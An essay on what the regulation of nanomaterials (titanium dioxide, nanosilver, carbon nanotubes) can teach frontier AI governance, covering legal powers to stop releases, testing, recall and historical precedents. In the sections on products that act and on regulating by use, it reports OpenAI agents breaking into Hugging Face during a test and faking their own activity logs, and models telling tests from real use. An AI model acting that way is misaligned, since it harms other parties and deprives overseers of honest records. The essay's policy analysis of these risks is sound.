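The EU put a milder version of the permission system in its 2009 cosmetics law, which has applied since July 2013. A company must notify the European Commission six months before it sells a cosmetic containing a nanomaterial, and supply data on the particles' size, toxicity and likely exposure. If the Commission has doubts, it asks its scientific committee for an opinion. The company can start selling after six months unless the Commission objects, but colourants, preservatives and sunscreen filters need approval in advance. The company must also put the word "nano" in brackets after the ingredient's name on the label, which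 lets shoppers avoid the ingredient but doesn't show whether it is harmful.

In 2024 the Commission used these notifications to ban several nanomaterials in cosmetics, including nanoscale copper, gold and platinum. The scientific committee had seen reasons for concern, such as particles that might enter the body and build up there. Companies had not supplied enough data to settle whether the ingredients were safe, so they lost the right to use them.

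The two decisions on titanium dioxide show that the outcome depends heavily on who has to produce the evidence. Manufacturers had used titanium dioxide, labelled E171, for decades to whiten sweets, chewing gum and sauces. Up to half the particles in E171, by number, are nanoscale. In May 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider the additive safe. It could not rule out that the particles damage DNA, so it could not set a safe daily amount, though it had not found that E171 harms people. The EU banned E171 in food in January 2022, with a six-month transition. Three years later, according to the OECD document, a Croatian institute was still developing laboratory methods for checking compliance.

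Ten months after the ban, the EU's General Court annulled a separate measure, the Commission's 2019 classification of titanium dioxide as suspected of causing cancer when inhaled as a fine powder. The classification had required warnings on products such as powdered pigments. The main evidence was an experiment in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling large amounts of the particles. Lungs that take in more dust than they can clear may develop tumours whatever the dust is made of, so the Commission's advisers had to work out how overloaded the rats' lungs were.

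The court ruled that the advisers had made a serious error by using the density of solid titanium dioxide to calculate how full the rats' lungs were. The rats had inhaled loose clumps of particles, which take up more room for the same weight, so their lungs were fuller than the advisers had calculated. The court also held that the law covers substances that cause cancer because of their own properties, not because of the quantity of dust. The Commission and France appealed, but the EU's highest court dismissed the appeals in August 2025.

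The EU could ban titanium dioxide in food but could not label the powder as a suspected carcinogen, though the evidence for both was disputed. Food law permits an additive only while regulators are satisfied that it is safe, so they could remove titanium dioxide because of doubts about its safety. But to classify a substance as a suspected carcinogen, regulators have to show that it meets the legal criteria, and the disputed evidence was not enough to do that.

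### Was it right to act without proof?

Supporters of precaution argue that some harms, such as cancers from inhaled fibres, appear too late to undo. Marchant and Sylvester quote Douglas Parr, Greenpeace's chief scientist, who wanted nanomaterials "considered hazardous until proven otherwise". They also give a commercial reason for acting early. People who come to distrust a technology, as many Europeans did with genetically modified food, may not accept later proof that it is safe.

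Parr's rule is a reasonable guide to handling a powder, but as a condition for selling one it would have stopped most of the industry for a long time. At the spending rate Choi and colleagues assumed in 2009, testing the nanomaterials already on the American market could have taken until 2062. A ban would have made companies spend more on testing, but many small firms would have closed before the results came in.

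Restrictions can also do harm. Reynolds warns that strict rules on new risks can increase total risk. NSPW is a possible example, since keeping it off the market may have left manufacturers using preservatives with far more silver. The court was right that EPA hadn't shown NSPW would replace those preservatives, but nobody had ruled that out. Marchant and Sylvester write that laws are very hard to amend, so a restriction based on early guesses may outlast the uncertainty that justified it.

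The size of the restriction matters as much as the strength of the evidence. Respirators and a ban on dumping waste in rivers cost a nanotube maker little, and they prevent serious harm if the product turns out to be dangerous. EPA can relax them when data arrive. The E171 ban is harder to judge because Health Canada reviewed much of the same evidence in 2022 and found no conclusive proof that the additive was a concern, so the EU may have banned a harmless ingredient. But E171 only made food look whiter, and the EU initially let medicines keep using it because replacing it might have caused shortages. The case for a general moratorium was much weaker, because it would have stopped useful products as well as trivial ones on the basis of a few studies.

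### Who can stop an AI model?

No Western country has a law that requires a developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. Authorities that want to stop one have to rely on other powers:

| Authority | Legal power in December 2026 | What it takes to use it |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Can request safety measures, or that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model | A breach of the AI Act, or serious concern about systemic risk |
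| US federal government | No general power to approve or block a release | No published standard |
| California | Can seek fines, but has no emergency power to shut down a model | A breach of SB 53, which the state must prove in court |
| China | Can require an assessment before a public launch | The provider has to show that its service meets the rules |

The European Commission has been able to enforce its powers under the Act since August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, it can request measures to reduce the risk. It can also request that a company restrict or withdraw a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". A company that refuses can face a fine. The Commission can act before anyone is hurt, but it must first gather evidence to justify doing so, and the developer can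 usually keep selling the model in the meantime.

China's AI rules come closest to EPA's system for new chemicals. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. However, the rules mostly cover prohibited content, including political content, rather than the catastrophic risks that concern the American states.

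The laws in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI. Suppose a developer's tests can't rule out that its new model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Under SB 53, California could penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework or misleading the public about it, but the law would give the state no way to stop a release that the framework allowed. The emergency shutdown power that Governor Newsom recommended in November would change this, but the Legislature has not yet acted.

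The federal position is the hardest to determine. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review, and OpenAI said within days that it would take part, as Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. Six weeks later, CNBC reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves, and that it had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6 (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a repost of CNBC's article). CNBC relied on two unnamed people for its main claim, and a White House official told it that the government does not approve releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the change as a shift of power from the companies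 to the government.

By the end of July, Hess (2026) had asked in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* whether the review was truly voluntary. In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government had still not published the framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. Companies can legally refuse a request, but those that depend on the government's goodwill may not feel free to.

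This arrangement may be quicker than legislation, and officials may have good reasons for keeping most customers from using a model that excels at hacking. But Londono (2026) warns in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and could threaten free speech. In the nanosilver cases, the judges could catch EPA's mistake about AGS-20 because the agency had published its rule, data and arithmetic. If the White House asks a company to hold back a model under an unpublished framework, a court has no stated standard to check the decision against.

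## Where does the comparison with AI hold, and where does it fail?

The first court ruling on nanosilver came about two years after EPA registered the product, and the silver particles had not changed in that time. An AI company may replace its best model several times in two years. Differences like this affect which lessons from nanotechnology apply to AI. Several groups of researchers and one large AI company have already drawn such lessons.

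### The lessons others have drawn

In 2023 Andrew Maynard, who had opposed a legal definition of nanomaterials, and Sean Dudley published a commentary in Nature Nanotechnology, which they summarised in The Conversation. They attributed much of nanotechnology's success to the range of people who helped to guide it, including activists and educators who were not experts in the science. They found AI policy much more closed, with the White House mainly consulting chief executives and Senate committees mainly hearing from technical experts. They argued that people from outside the field should take part early and often, because they can understand a technology's implications without knowing how it works.

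Wide consultation probably helped nanotechnology avoid the hostility that genetically modified food met in Europe. But it did not show which nanotubes cause cancer or lead most firms to report what they made. Maynard praises the effort, but he also helped to run it.

Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021), in *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, derive six lessons from research on earlier technologies:

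- Governments should share decisions with civic groups as well as industry.
- The state should do more than correct market failures.
- Policy should aim at social problems and not only at growth.
- Countries should cooperate on research.
- AI ethics should build on decades of work on computing. Medical ethics is a poor model because it assumes that the research is desirable in the first place.
- Developers should anticipate the effects of their work, include the public, reflect on their own aims and change course when necessary.

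These are sensible but general. Ulnicane and colleagues also reviewed 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018. In these, governments and consultants often warned that regulation might be premature because AI was hard to define and poorly understood, but they hardly ever raised the same objection to codes of ethics. Defra reasoned similarly in 2006, when it wanted more evidence before requiring firms to report but not before relying on them to report voluntarily.

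Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology*, draw 15 lessons: seven from biotechnology, four from nanotechnology and four from AI. The nanotechnology lessons are to develop oversight alongside the science, expect the EU to legislate alone, distrust both promises and warnings, and take social and ethical concerns seriously. They think that international bodies shaped the field more than voluntary national schemes did. A committee that the International Organization for Standardization founded in 2005 had published 110 nanotechnology standards by the time they wrote the paper.

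One lesson from biotechnology is supported by unusually direct evidence. American food companies resisted labelling genetically modified food for years because they feared labels would frighten customers. When Vermont made labels compulsory, trust in the food increased. AI companies that want to keep incident reports secret may be making the same mistake.

In December 2024 Microsoft gathered independent experts from eight fields, including nanoscience, nuclear energy and medicines, to explain how each field tests for risk. Dionne's nanoscience study, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, describes uses as different as catalysts, batteries and drug delivery. The company's summary of the project, *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, concludes that nanoscience and genome editing are instructive for AI because in all three the risks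 depend heavily on the application. It reports that experts favoured flexible rules for particular uses because risk thresholds are hard to set in the abstract. Microsoft's August 2025 white paper of the same title adds recommendations for policymakers.

Microsoft has an interest in this conclusion because it sells AI, and rules about uses shift some of the burden from the companies that supply a model to the customers who apply it. But *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) independently recommends regulating uses and their impact, and using technical proxies sparingly.

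EPA's treatment of carbon nanotubes partly supports the argument for regulating AI by its uses, because the agency could allow a nanotube in batteries and still require a company to ask before putting it in spray paint. The argument fails for harms that occur before a model has any use. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no customer or application to regulate.

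### Who makes it, and who can test it

Few companies can train a frontier model, and governments know which ones they are. The poor response to the British and American nanomaterial schemes is therefore weak evidence of whether AI developers will cooperate. Genetically modified food is a better guide. Since the 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has invited companies to submit safety data before they sell a modified food, and Marchant and colleagues report that every company that has brought one to market has done so. In January 2001 the FDA proposed making the process compulsory, but it never finished the rule.

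These companies were few and easy to identify, and they needed the trust of both the regulator and a suspicious public. A legal study that Marchant and colleagues cite calls the process "voluntary in name, but virtually compelled in fact", which could also describe the White House's reviews of AI models in 2026. So voluntary requests are more likely to work with AI than they were with nanomaterials, at least while there are few developers. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can modify it, and regulators face many small producers they cannot identify, as they did with nanomaterials.

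AI is harder for outside researchers to test than nanomaterials were. University toxicologists and government scientists could obtain nanotubes and test them without depending on the manufacturer. Outsiders need a developer's cooperation to study an unreleased model, and the developer usually has more computing power and more people who understand the system than they do.

Methods for evaluating AI are also immature. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the government's AI testing centre, calls AI measurement an emerging field and lists basic open questions, such as what current evaluations measure and whether their results apply in real-world settings. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) warns that benchmarks cannot give assurances about how a system will perform in other domains or for other groups of users.

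Microsoft says reliable testing requires a precise account of what is being tested, standard methods, and results that people can interpret. Nanomaterial researchers lacked the first two for years. The case for agreeing on tests early is therefore stronger for AI. Regulators also need a right of access to AI systems, which they did not need for nanomaterials because they could buy the powders.

### Speed and recall

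People once thought that nanotechnology, like AI, was moving too fast for the law. In *What Does the History of Technology Regulation Teach Us about Nano Oversight?*, Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott (2009) wrote that its pace was perhaps too rapid for any regulatory framework. They suggested giving laws an expiry date or requiring regular independent reviews.

Regulators fell behind even though the common nanomaterials barely changed. EPA took seven years to write one reporting rule, and the European Commission finished reviewing its definition of nanomaterials more than seven years late. The main effect of those delays was that officials had less information. An AI rule that took seven years to write might describe systems that nobody used any more, so the regular updating that was useful for nanomaterials becomes essential.

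Marchant and colleagues concluded in 2024 that traditional regulation could not keep pace with AI. They were right that Congress would struggle, but California and New York both passed frontier AI laws within two years. Keeping such laws current is harder than passing them, because provisions such as compute thresholds become outdated.

If something goes wrong after release, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user at once. A sunscreen manufacturer can withdraw its product from shops, but it cannot recover the particles that have already washed into the sea. This makes it more reasonable to release a hosted model under close monitoring and correct it later than to do the same with a nanomaterial. The company loses this ability if it publishes the model's weights or a thief copies them, because nobody can recall every copy. For those models,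 checks before release matter at least as much as they did for nanomaterials.

### Products that act

The most important difference for reporting rules is that an AI model can mislead its developer. A nanotube behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, but some AI models can tell a test from real use, and OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs during the attack on Hugging Face. A French supplier that describes its powder honestly gives officials most of what the register needs, whereas an AI developer may report honestly and still be wrong about its model.

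Reporting is still worth having. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public. But a developer can report only what it has noticed. A register of AI incidents therefore depends on monitoring that the AI system cannot tamper with, a requirement that no nanomaterial register had.

### The worst case and rivalry between countries

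In the plausible worst case, nanomaterials would have acted like asbestos, causing cancer in many workers over several decades. Regulators could have cut exposure after the first cases, though too late for people who had already inhaled the fibres. Regulators might not be able to limit the harm even that much in an engineered pandemic, or if nobody could bring an AI system back under control.

As a rough rule, a precaution is worth its cost if the probability of the harm, multiplied by the damage the precaution would prevent, is greater than that cost. A $100 million precaution that would prevent $10 billion of damage is therefore justified if the harm is more than 1% likely. If it would prevent $10 trillion of damage, any probability above 0.001% is enough.

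Taken literally, this would justify almost any restriction, because nobody can tell a probability of one in 100,000 from one in ten million. Self-replicating nanobots also had an unlimited worst case, and the Royal Society was right to cover them only in an annex, since nobody could say how to build one. The extreme AI scenarios deserve more weight because there is evidence for some of the steps involved, both from developers' own tests and from the break-ins of 2026. That evidence is a reason to act earlier than governments did on nanomaterials, but it is not enough to determine which restrictions are sensible.

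Countries competed over nanotechnology, and the US government had put more than $40 billion into it by 2024. But governments could still share safety tests through the OECD, because data on the toxicity of titanium dioxide gave nobody a military advantage. Some AI safety tests, such as testing whether a model can hack a power grid, are harder to share because the tests themselves are sensitive.

Ulnicane and colleagues found that some AI policy documents and media reports already described a "new space race". They warn that this framing discourages cooperation by treating one country's gain as another's loss. Rivalry makes a shared testing programme harder to organise for AI. It also makes acting alone riskier, because a government that restricts its own developers may help a rival's.

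### If nanomaterials did little harm, can AI wait?

Looking back, Marchant and colleagues write that nanotechnology's "risks were overhyped and promises oversold". They see no evidence of a new wave of diseases like mesothelioma or silicosis among people who make nanomaterials. A sceptic could conclude that governments lost little by regulating lightly and should wait for AI to cause harm before they restrict it. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, similarly wants Congress to override state laws on the design, development and training of AI models, and federal agencies to police "demonstrated harms".

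The history of biotechnology supports the sceptic's case. In 1986, partly at the industry's request, the US government adopted a framework for regulating genetically engineered products. Scientific bodies later concluded that the products were no riskier than conventional ones. The Obama, Trump and Biden administrations all told agencies to simplify the rules, but the agencies made only minor changes. Direct regulatory costs now exceed $35 million per product, which few companies other than large multinationals can afford.

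The argument is weak because it treats missing evidence of harm as evidence of safety. If nobody in a group of *n* people develops a disease, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The American study of nanotube workers included 108 people. Even if none of them developed mesothelioma, the risk could be as high as 2.8%. To rule out a risk of one in 1,000, researchers would have to follow about 3,000 workers for decades and find no cases.

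The same rule applies to AI tests. If a model behaves safely in all of 1,000 trials, it could still fail up to 0.3% of the time, or 3,000 times in a million tasks. The rule holds only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

Oversight was also stricter for some materials than others, and EPA's conditions on new carbon nanotubes may explain some of the good record. Even if nanomaterials do turn out to be fairly safe, that is little evidence about AI. Somebody who reasoned from asbestos or leaded petrol would reach the opposite conclusion, and we can't predict what an AI agent will do from any of these materials.

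Regulators who wait for demonstrated harm assume that people will recognise it. In 2006 a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano went on sale in Germany, and within days dozens of people complained of breathing problems. Several went to hospital, and campaigners called for a global moratorium on nanotechnology. The German government then announced that the product contained no nanotechnology. Marchant, Sylvester and Abbott point out that public concern quickly faded, even though the victims were just as ill. With mesothelioma, people could instead miss a harm that a nanomaterial had caused, because decades might pass before anybody connected the disease with a particular powder.

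Early rules can outlast the fears that produced them, so they should be easy to revise. But that risk is a poor reason to delay regulating AI until it causes harm, since it has already caused some.

### Would nuclear or biological precedents fit better?

The opposite objection is that nanomaterial regulation was far too slow to be a model for AI. German authorities spent seven years evaluating the environmental effects of nanoscale zinc oxide, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked another company within days. Microsoft notes that strict testing of products such as aircraft and medicines before sale often began after well-documented failures. If the first major AI failure could be irreversible, governments would do better to learn from technologies they tried to control before a disaster.

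*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The table gives Vermeer's assessment of those four and adds nanomaterials and frontier AI.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Nanomaterials | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
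| Safety or security risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly civilian | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | No | Yes, for the largest models |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Chips, but not copies of a model |

No column matches frontier AI exactly. The Internet is the least helpful precedent because nobody saw an obvious threat to human safety, so governments could leave its design largely to engineers.

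The history of US encryption controls is mainly a warning for AI regulation. For two decades the government restricted exports of products with strong encryption, which it classed as munitions. Determined foreign users got strong encryption anyway, and American software companies lost sales. Some products included weaker encryption to satisfy the export rules, which left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. Vermeer advises policymakers to be wary of any plan that depends heavily on stopping the spread of software or model weights.

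Genetic engineering is the best example of restraint before anyone had shown harm. In the early 1970s scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes could cause cancer. Scientists voluntarily paused certain experiments, and university and industry laboratories all observed the pause. In 1975 about 140 people, including five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that the research could resume under restrictions.

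Vermeer attributes this success to a small community that shared a view of the risks and kept to technical questions of safety. Those conditions had weakened by 2018, when a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies despite regulations and public warnings. Other researchers had known about the work but had not stopped it. AI is more like the later case, since it involves far more money and much less agreement about the dangers. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a call for a pause in AI development, which even many of its signatories ignored. Vermeer thought that a serious incident might change this, but the break-ins of 2026 have not led to an industry-wide pause, although Anthropic decided on its own to delay training its next model.

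The nuclear precedent is more encouraging. President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them. Governments concentrated on what they could see and count, such as nuclear material, weapons tests and missiles, because scientific knowledge was much harder to contain. Vermeer thinks a similar international agency could suit AI if it poses grave risks, takes large resources to develop and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. The largest training runs come close to meeting these conditions today, but AI would no longer meet them if developers could build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

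But nuclear inspectors can tell when a missing quantity of material matters, because the International Atomic Energy Agency treats about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. Nobody can yet name an amount of computation or a test score that marks a comparable threshold for AI. An AI inspectorate would have to find one, and until then it would face much the same problem as EPA and Defra did with nanomaterials.
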